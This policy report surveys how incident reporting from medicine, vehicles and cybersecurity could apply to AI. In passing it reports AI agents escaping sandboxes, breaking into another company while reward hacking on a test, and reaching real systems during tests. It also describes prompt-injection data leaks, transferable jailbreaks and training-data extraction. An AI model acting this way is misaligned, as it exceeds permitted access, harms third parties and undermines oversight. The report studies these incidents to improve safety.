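Publicity about one chatbot distorts the ratio more than publicity about chatbots in general. If newspapers cover a lawsuit over a death linked to chatbot A, and 60 more users report old conversations that they would otherwise have forgotten, the ratio rises to 9.4 even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the coverage is about chatbots in general, and reports of self-harm double for all of them, the ratio barely moves, to 3.9. Publicity can also hide a signal. If chatbot A leaks private messages and 3,000 users complain, self-harm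 falls to 1% of its reports and the ratio drops to 1, which would suggest no problem.

Growth in use does not change the ratio if new users behave like existing ones. If chatbot A doubles its users, a and b both double and the ratio stays at 4, whereas a simple count of reports would double. But the ratio can shift when the kind of user changes. Teenagers may report self-harm more often whichever chatbot they use, so a chatbot that becomes popular in schools will have a higher ratio even if it treats teenagers the same way its rivals do. The ratio also depends on which products are in the comparison group. Adding an AI programming tool with 10,000 complaints about bad code, and none about self-harm, would double the ratio to 8.

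Analysts can reduce these errors by comparing teenagers with teenagers and companion chatbots with companion chatbots, and by calculating the ratio separately for the weeks before and after a news story. To do this, they need the user's age band, the product's name and version, and the date of the event, and they need everyone to put similar harms in the same category. The PRR can be calculated from the reports alone, whereas the method of pooling individual reports described earlier also requires each group's share of users. The PRR is therefore one of the easiest tools to adopt for monitoring AI, provided people use it only to decide what to investigate.

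### What happens when the medical device is AI

The FDA has cleared hundreds of devices that contain AI, many of them for reading medical images, so MAUDE can be used to test directly whether an existing passive system picks up AI failures. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched for reports on 823 of these devices between 2010 and 2023 and found 943. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, which leaves fewer than 20 reports in 14 years for the other 800 or so devices combined.

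Some of these devices probably made errors that nobody reported as malfunctions, although it is possible that nearly all of them worked perfectly. Suppose an AI tool marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have a tumour two years later. The software ran normally, nobody remembers which version read the scan, and the hospital treats the case as a missed diagnosis, if it investigates at all. Babic and colleagues point out that an algorithm can also become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. No single result then looks like a malfunction, which is what the reporting form was designed to record.

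Hospitals also have no agreed method for spotting, in their own safety reports, when AI played a part in an event that endangered a patient, according to Economou, a speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

The few reports that arrive can be informative. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than Algorithms*, read 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. In 82% of them, the problem began with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to have harmed somebody. An AI incident form should therefore record both what the system got wrong and what the person did with its output. In the tenancy case, that includes whether the clerk looked at the two dates of birth.

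Much medical use of AI falls outside MAUDE. General-purpose chatbots and most products that write up appointments don't count as medical devices, so their makers don't have to report to it, no matter how many patients rely on them.

### Searching records instead of waiting

When nobody notices a harm, a better reporting form won't help much. Active surveillance means searching existing records for harm without waiting for a report. Congress told the FDA to build a system for this in 2007, and after a pilot the FDA launched Sentinel in full in 2016. It draws on the records of health insurers and hospital groups covering many millions of patients, but the FDA holds no central copy. A typical query takes four steps:

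1. Each insurer or hospital group converts its records into a common format, so that a given prescription or diagnosis has the same code and position everywhere.
2. The FDA asks a question, and a coordinating centre writes one program to answer it.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers, behind its own security.
4. Only totals go back to the centre, such as how many people took a drug, for how many days, and how many of them went to hospital with bleeding.

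The case of dabigatran shows why reports of harm need to be compared with total use. The FDA approved this drug, which prevents blood clots, in 2010 and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. The older alternative, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known this for half a century and seldom reported it. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes how the FDA used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs. Bleeding was less common with dabigatran, contrary to what the reports had suggested. Its users had 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds for every 100,000 days of treatment, against 3.5 for warfarin users. For bleeding inside the skull, the figures were 0.8 and 2.4.

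That comparison did little to adjust for differences between the patients who received each drug. Graham, Reichman and colleagues (2015) later studied 134,000 elderly patients, adjusting for such differences, and found that dabigatran did cause far less bleeding in the skull but about 28% more serious bleeding in the stomach and bowel. Researchers can calculate a rate from records, which they can't do from reports, but they still have to compare similar groups.

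Sentinel works because insurers happen to pay for both prescriptions and hospital stays, so a single organisation has records of who took a drug and what happened to them. AI mostly lacks such linked records. A chatbot's developer has no access to hospital records, and those records have no field showing that a patient had been talking to a chatbot. It would therefore be very hard to start an AI version of Sentinel with chatbots and mental health.

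Monitoring could begin with organisations that hold records of both what an AI system produced and what happened afterwards. A hospital group knows which scans an AI tool read and which patients later turned out to have cancer. A bank knows which loans its software approved and which borrowers defaulted. Firms that screen rental applicants could run one short program over their own files to count the applicants they had screened and those they had rejected because of a court record with a different date of birth. If they reported totals of four million and 6,000 (invented figures), a regulator would learn that at least 0.15% of applicants had probably lost a flat because of someone else's record, even if none of them had complained or known that AI was involved.

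A system like Sentinel for AI would require every firm to record the product, model version, date, decision and outcome in the same way. Somebody independent would have to write the queries, and firms would need rules against returning totals so small that they identify a person. Developers have already let outside researchers query their usage data, running the queries themselves and returning only summaries. But Sentinel's participants have contracts and funding from a regulator with a mandate from Congress, and no American agency has a comparable mandate for AI in general.

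The queries would also have to run often, because by the end of a two-year study, the developer would usually have replaced the model being studied. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, another American network of health records, checks for side effects repeatedly as data arrive rather than waiting for a study to finish. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that this finds side effects faster.

### Compulsory reporting for automated vehicles

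The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring crash reports for automated driving in June 2021. An existing law lets it order any company to file reports, so it did not need a new one. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road throughout.

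A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the result meets one of these conditions:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
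| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The 30-second rule stops a company from arguing that the software had handed control back to the driver just before impact. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, whereas California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The reporting thresholds differ even more. A crash must be recorded in a federal database even if a driverless car only dents a parked van, but California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

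NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep such details confidential, because the written account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. For AI systems in general, the software version would be at least as important.

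The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, loosened the reporting rules. It extended the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet that deadline, while the agency itself often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and exempted many minor crashes. These are sensible ways to reduce work, but they make it harder to compare the number of reports before and after the amendment. If the number fell after June 2025, the new thresholds would be the first explanation to check.

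A compulsory scheme of this kind is cheap. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the 106 companies now named in the order, and a few newcomers, will submit about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, at roughly two hours each. The agency puts the labour cost at $2.4 million a year, or about $22,000 per company. It also reports that crashes involving Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations. This is the agency's own account, and it doesn't show how many crashes the investigations prevented. The order runs for three years at a time, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

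### What the crash reports leave out

The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines this broadly, to include lawsuits, customer complaints and news stories that the company hasn't verified. But a company doesn't have to look for crashes itself. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month after that crash. According to Consumer Reports, Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to detect crashes.

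The NTSB, which investigated both crashes, recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes when they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its definition. The state laws on frontier AI have the same weakness.

The published crash counts are also misleading because some manufacturers know more than others about their cars' crashes. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Ranking manufacturers by reported crashes may therefore make the one with the best crash data look the least safe.

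The biggest omission is mileage. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 200 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 20 over two million (invented figures). The second company has a tenth of the crashes, but its cars are more dangerous, with ten crashes per million miles compared with two. California collects mileage from companies that test driverless cars there, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to calculate a rate. Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage nationally. The agency refused, arguing that the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

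That is a fair defence of the order's original purpose, since one strange crash can reveal a defect whatever the mileage. But the public still can't tell from this source whether automated cars are becoming safer. An AI reporting law could avoid this problem by requiring each company to report one extra figure every quarter that it already has, such as the number of tasks its agents carried out.

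NHTSA also declined to collect near misses, because of the extra work for companies. Some harm involves no collision. In July 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reported that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. If a patient died because a driverless vehicle blocked an ambulance without touching it, the order would not require a report, since it defines a crash as a physical impact. NHTSA demanded solutions from the companies by the end of that month. It could do so because it also takes complaints from the public and follows the news, which a regulator of AI would need to do as well.

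### The Stanford proposal

In 2025, Gailmard and three colleagues at Stanford University proposed that the United States build a reporting system for AI from parts like these. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems, including FAERS, VAERS and NASA's scheme for pilots. Their plan has two tiers. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Everyone else, including deployers and users, could report less serious harm voluntarily.

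One office would take in the reports and pass each to the agency that already deals with the relevant field. The list of reportable events would start narrow, and officials would revise it regularly as they learned what was going wrong. California has amended its data breach law this way several times, for example to add biometric data. University researchers would help analyze the reports, as they have in RADAR, a drug safety project that found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and passive surveillance had missed.

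Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same researchers, argues that none of this necessarily needs a new agency or massive spending. NHTSA's figures support the point about spending, at least for car companies. The government's costs are harder to judge, because someone has to read the reports.

Drug monitoring shows that one reporting system can handle very different harms. FAERS covers reactions ranging from a rash to liver failure with one basic form and a shared dictionary of medical terms. Wei and Heim observe that harms from general-purpose AI can also differ in their form, their setting and the people they affect, which might raise doubts that a single system could cope with them. A suicide, a break-in by an AI agent and a wrongly rejected tenant, for example, seem to have little in common. The FDA's MedWatch programme takes reports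 about devices as well as drugs, while vaccines have their own system, VAERS. A regulator can therefore share a form across some products and use a separate one for others.

Dixon and Frase propose a standard set of minimum requirements that each sector can adapt. Every report would contain the product, the model and version behind it, the date, what the system did and who was harmed. Further questions would depend on the field, and so would the agency that receives the answers. It might look like this:

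| Event | Further questions | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool misses a tumour on a scan | What kind of scanner? Did the doctor read the image first? | FDA |
| A driverless car hits a cyclist | How fast was it going? Was it within its design conditions? | NHTSA |
| A screening agent confuses two applicants | Which records did it match? Did a clerk check? | Federal Trade Commission (consumer protection) |
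| An agent breaks into a company's network | Which accounts did it use? What did it copy? | CISA (cybersecurity) |

The shared questions are the reason to have one system instead of four. If the same model were behind the missed tumour and the mistaken tenancy decision, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission would each see a single odd case. An analyst who could search both sets of reports by model and version might see a common fault. The harms are too varied for some uses of the data, however. For example, a combined total of missed tumours, collisions and lost flats would be meaningless.

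Gailmard and colleagues accept that a narrow start would put some known harms, such as bias, outside the compulsory tier at first.

That concession may go further than necessary. The state laws on frontier AI have narrow lists of reportable events because they include only catastrophes, but a list can also be narrow because its events are precisely defined, as NHTSA's is. An engineer can tell in seconds whether an airbag went off, and the agency gets thousands of usable reports a year from its list. A first list for AI could include similarly precise events, such as an agent logging in with a password that nobody gave it, or a court or regulator finding that an AI system had matched a person to someone else's record.

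## Can cybersecurity's ways of sharing flaws and attacks be extended to AI?

Over about 30 years, software companies and governments have built channels for reporting weaknesses in code, warning others about attackers and recording break-ins. AI systems are software too, so extending these channels would be cheaper than building new ones. But the channels work best when a flaw is either present or absent, belongs to one supplier's product and can be removed, and flaws in AI models often don't meet these conditions.

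### How a weakness in software gets a number

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that Log4j, a free program that thousands of other products use to keep logs, would run an attacker's code if it logged a certain line of text. The engineer reported the flaw privately to the volunteers who maintained Log4j. Private reporting is the first step in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the supplier time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, and the flaw becomes public once the fix is out or the time is up. Publishing immediately would help attackers, but the supplier would have little reason to hurry if the flaw were going to stay secret forever.

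The flaw also received a number, CVE-2021-44228, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known flaws that MITRE runs with US government money. Several hundred organisations, many of them software suppliers, can issue numbers. Each entry describes a flaw and lists the affected products and versions. A hospital could use the number to ask every supplier whether their products contained the flaw, and scanning software could search for it. This did not prevent all harm, because attackers began using the flaw before the maintainers released a fix in December, and the first fix was incomplete.

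The system already handles some AI flaws. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a company's private data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it as CVE-2025-32711. It suited the CVE list because it was in one company's product and let an outsider reach data they should not have had access to.

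### Warnings between companies

A bank that notices an attacker may want to warn other banks without its customers finding out. American companies exchange such warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. Suppose a bank's staff receive emails with a link that installs malicious software. The bank sends the link to the finance industry's centre, where analysts check it, remove the bank's name and warn the other members, whose software can then block the link. Each warning has a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol that shows who may see it, from red for named recipients only to clear for anybody.

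The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, works in a similar way. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) covers voluntary reports of incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and describes how the agency validates, analyses and anonymises what companies send it before passing it on.

Lawyers may object to such exchanges, because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law and a warning can reveal a failure that customers might sue over. A US law removes much of that risk for cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share threat information in the ways it authorises, and exempts that information from disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before sharing it.

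The Act was written to last ten years, and since that term ended in 2025 Congress has let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House of Representatives put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long renewal only with new limits on CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Companies could still exchange warnings after a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service expects some would be less willing to do so.

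The Act does not specifically address AI. A trick that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data would probably qualify as threat information, but evidence that a chatbot encourages delusions probably would not. Two developers sharing such evidence could therefore not count on the same protection.

### Reports to the government

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to give the government more complete information about cyberattacks. Organisations in fields such as energy, banking and health care would have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

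CISA's incident reporting rule under CIRCIA has not taken effect, so only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA for now. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and held further public meetings in June 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, so the final version may cover fewer organisations than the proposal.

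AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. The largest AI developers may be covered anyway, because the proposed rule applies to most organisations above a certain size in the listed sectors, which include information technology.

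CIRCIA would give only a partial account of an attack by an AI agent, because it requires the victim to report. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered both companies, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in to its systems. OpenAI might have had to report the damage its agents did to its own infrastructure, but not their attack on another company. CISA would have received a good description of an intrusion by an unknown party, which is roughly what Hugging Face published at the time.

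### Flaws that come and go

The Log4j flaw worked every time, so the maintainers could see it for themselves within minutes. An AI model may misbehave in only a few of many identical attempts. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears in 2% of runs, a developer who tries to reproduce it 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98^50) and may dismiss the report as a mistake. The developer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. To be 95% confident that a fix has brought the rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A CVE entry lists affected versions, but for a flaw like this, users would also need to know how often it occurs and under what conditions.

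One flaw can also affect models from several developers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of odd characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. Unlike with Log4j, no maintainer was responsible for a shared component, so each developer had to test for the problem and deal with it separately.

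Some flaws in AI models have no patch. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, so the security custom of delaying publication worked as intended. But they pointed out that blocking this request would stop only one way of exploiting the flaw, because the model would still have memorised the text. A supplier of ordinary software can usually rewrite the faulty lines, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model, or put a filter around it and hope that nobody finds a way past it.

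The reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed is that attackers could use it, but bias and some other flaws in AI systems harm people without an attack. If a developer takes 90 days to fix an agent that wrongly rejects prospective tenants, applicants lose flats in the meantime and don't know that they have grounds to complain. For such flaws, a short delay to let the developer check the finding makes sense, but a long one mainly protects the developer.

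### One report for every developer affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems. It defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that breaks a system's stated or implied policies on safety, security or other unwanted effects, which includes bias as well as break-ins. Outside researchers would have a standard report form and rules for responsible testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept all these kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it affects.

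An invented flaw in the models behind tenant-screening products shows how this might work.

1. A researcher at a tenants' charity makes up 2,000 rental applicants, half with common English surnames and half with common Vietnamese ones. Each applicant comes with a court record for somebody who has the same name but a different date of birth. The researcher asks models from three developers whether the two are the same person. Model A gets this wrong for 15 of the 1,000 English names and 60 of the Vietnamese ones, model B for 10 and 40, and model C for none.
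2. The researcher fills in one form, with the model versions, the dates, the error rates and the people likely to suffer. Because no single answer proves the pattern, the researcher attaches all the prompts and outputs, with a calculation showing that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.
3. The developers' terms of use might forbid this kind of testing. The legal promise means that they won't sue the researcher or close the account, provided that the researcher kept to the rules, for instance by using made-up people.
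4. The centre gives the flaw a number and sends the report to all three developers, to the cloud companies that host the models and to the firms that sell screening products.
5. Developer A reproduces the errors but can't remove them before its next model. A screening firm can act sooner, by adding a few lines of ordinary code that reject any match between records with different dates of birth. Developer C confirms that its model passes.
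6. The researcher repeats the test on the screening product. After 3,000 trials without an error, the rate is probably below 0.1%, and the centre publishes the report and the replies.

Without the centre, the researcher would probably have written to developer A, the worst of the three, and developer B and the screening firms might never have heard of the problem. A firm that had not trained any model provided the most useful fix.

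Step 4 is the hardest to carry out. The centre would need to know which screening products use models A and B, but the hosts keep that information private. The centre could ask each developer to forward the report to its customers, but an open-weight model may have users whom its developer can't identify and who can be reached only through publication. The centre would also need strong security, because criminals would want to steal its list of unfixed flaws.

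Developers may also dispute whether something is a flaw. A database supplier will rarely argue that its product was meant to let strangers see its contents, but an AI developer might reply that its model was never intended for matching court records and that the screening firm is responsible for the error. A centre with no power over developers could at least publish that reply next to the test results and let customers decide whether to believe it.

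### What developers tell one another

The largest developers have built a smaller exchange of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, sets out what the agreement covers:

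| Members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks; data planted to corrupt a model's training |
| Threats | People trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with making weapons; offensive hacking; a model acting autonomously |

Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as testing their own models or improving their defences. A company that learns how someone got past a rival's safeguards could check whether the same method works on its own model. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets.

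This covers part of what Longpre and colleagues want, since one company's discovery can reach five others. But so far the information has gone only to members. The Forum hopes to add other developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. The tenancy flaw would not qualify, because it involves neither large-scale harm nor bypassing a safeguard.

Outsiders can read the agreement's categories but can't check whether it works. The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and reports concrete improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no count of the items shared and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another warned it. The agreement covers autonomous behaviour, so OpenAI could have warned the other members after it saw models leave its sandbox in May 2026, but the public can't find out whether it did. The Forum could publish yearly totals, such as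 how many flaws members shared and how many of those the recipients found in their own models, without revealing any company's secrets.

The Forum also advises lawmakers to define reportable incidents precisely and leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels, because broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That concern is reasonable, but narrow duties would also require less reporting from the Forum's own members. If near misses are shared only within a private group of developers, nobody else can learn from them.

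It also objects to deadlines so short that companies would have to report before they understand what went wrong. Yet that same reasoning led OpenAI to delay for a month over the Medicare breach. CIRCIA avoids the problem by requiring an initial report and then updates as the organisation learns more.

### The AI centre that has yet to open

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre through which companies would share information about threats to AI security. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the government's AI testing centre and the national cyber director's office. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC not tied to one industry. That would suit AI, because a flaw in one model can affect banks, hospitals and letting agencies.

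In February 2026, a senior CISA official described the planned AI information-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December, there was still no public sign that it had opened.

The government and industry have since started or proposed other groups with overlapping roles. In July the White House announced a group to help AI developers and providers of essential services share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In August an industry alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The White House's AI task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting, and at a meeting on 12 November it discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency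 services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports.

CISA, which already receives cyber incident reports, is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts said the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 7 December, the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share more threat information voluntarily (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026).

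*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres rather than creating a new one. Their members trust them, and a hospital's security staff are more likely to read a warning from the health-sector ISAC they already use than from a new body. But separate centres might not connect reports about the same model. One small team could compare the centres' AI reports, while the centres continued to deliver the warnings. ISACs deal with security threats, so either arrangement would need a wider remit to accept the report about Vietnamese surnames.

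### Were the escapes ordinary security failures?

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were less novel than they looked. Thallam attributes them to the companies' faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting their developers, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. On this view, it hardly matters whether the newest models are as dangerous as their makers believe. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly require companies to report incidents.

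Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, and Claude could reach the real visa form during a test that needed only a practice copy. A properly closed network would have prevented both incidents, whatever the models attempted.

NIST officials Raunak and Cihon proposed separating attacks on an AI system from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop). Attacks include stealing a model or feeding it hidden instructions. The second category includes invented facts, encouragement of self-harm and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

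The July attack shows why one category isn't enough. Hugging Face experienced it as a conventional break-in, which would have fit well in CISA's new reporting form, since the form covers malware, hacking techniques and insider threats. For OpenAI it was closer to reward hacking, because many of the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The working definition of the second category requires actual harm, so it excludes an agent that left its sandbox but touched nothing, a case that the newer term "control incident" includes.

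Thallam's argument is strongest for tests, because a developer can cut a test off from the internet. It is weaker for products such as an agent that books travel, which needs a web browser and a way to pay. The operator can limit what such an agent does but can't isolate it. To prevent the next mistake, the operator has to know which instructions and model versions lead an agent to exceed its limits, and how often. A security report that records only how the agent got in doesn't include this information.

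Members of Congress are having a similar argument. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December, House Democrats called for new rules for AI companies after the hacks, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Companies can apply old security standards and still report control incidents separately. Private companies' reports to CISA are voluntary for now, so the agency could probably add a few questions to its form without a new law. It could ask whether an AI agent carried out the intrusion, which model and version the agent ran on, and whether anybody had told the agent to do it.

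## What would make companies report candidly?

A candid report on the Hugging Face attack would describe the eight weeks of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Other developers could use it to check their own test environments for the same weaknesses, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also use it to argue that the company had known of the danger for weeks. It would be much safer for OpenAI to mention only "anomalous behaviour" and a fix, though such a report would be almost useless to everyone else.

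According to Hoefer, a report on what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Rivals could also learn about an unreleased model from it, and attackers could learn which safeguards are weak. Hoefer expects courts to use a growing body of reports to tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Negligence cases often depend on that distinction, so one developer's report makes it harder for the next developer to argue that it could not have foreseen a similar failure. This helps victims, but it gives the whole industry a reason to prefer vague reports.

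### Six legal worries

**Civil liability.** People harmed in an incident may sue, and the company's own report could be their best evidence. Lawmakers can bar courts from admitting it. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyberattacks, does this for a company's report and for drafts written solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still demand logs, emails and other records, but this disadvantages victims who can't afford to work out from those records what the company has already explained to the government.

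Regulators can promise to reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. In exchange for the reports, the public gives up some fines and some deterrence.

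**Legal privilege.** A company can usually keep its lawyers' analysis of an incident out of court, but most American courts hold that showing the analysis to a regulator waives this privilege. An investigation may not be privileged even if lawyers commission it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers often tell investigators to put less in writing. Under CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents, reporting does not waive privilege. The drawbacks are that victims can't see an analysis the government has read, and companies have more reason to label ordinary engineering work as legal advice.

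Journalists and competitors can file public-records requests for the reports an agency holds. California, New York and Illinois already exempt developers' reports from these requests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a confidential federal system in which only government agencies could see sensitive specifications. Under such exemptions, outsiders can't check whether officials acted on a warning. An exemption that expired after two years, when the model concerned would usually be obsolete, would harm the public less than a permanent one.

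Competition law can discourage developers from sharing incident reports, because rivals who meet to compare incidents might also agree on prices or on delaying an expensive safeguard. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act provides an antitrust exemption, but only for sharing information about cyber threats. Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A broad exemption could shelter a cartel, but one limited to listed kinds of technical information would carry little risk.

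**Defamation.** The firm behind the tenant-screening product might report that a developer's model confuses people who share a name, when the fault is in the firm's own instructions to the model. The developer could then sue for defamation over lost sales. US law protects banks from suits by customers whose transactions they report as suspicious. An AI law could similarly protect companies that make honest mistakes, but not those that knowingly make false statements. A developer wrongly blamed through an honest mistake could not then claim damages, so it should at least have a right to reply.

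Congress dealt with most of these worries in a single law in 1998, when companies were reluctant to discuss whether their computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act stopped plaintiffs from using a company's statements about its readiness as proof that those statements were true. It also made defamation suits harder to win and created a temporary exemption from antitrust law. It did not protect statements that a company knew to be false, and it left companies liable for the failures themselves. Year 2000 failures were an easier problem than the effects of AI, because everybody knew which flaw to look for and when it would cause trouble.

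### When does silence pay?

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into another firm's network. If the incident becomes known, the developer expects to lose $12 million (all figures here are invented): $5 million to settle lawsuits, $4 million for a fine and $3 million in lost business. Writing a report costs another $1 million in staff and lawyers' time. Reporting therefore costs $13 million for certain, while staying silent costs $12 million only if somebody else reveals the incident.

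Let q be the chance of discovery and P the extra penalty for hiding the incident, in millions of dollars. Silence is cheaper when

q × (12 + P) < cost of reporting

The table applies this to four designs. Immunity removes the lawsuits and the fine. In the two mandatory designs, the penalty for silence is $20 million, and in the second, a company that reports promptly also avoids the $4 million fine. Public credit, such as a regulator's praise that helps a company win customers, is worth $2 million.

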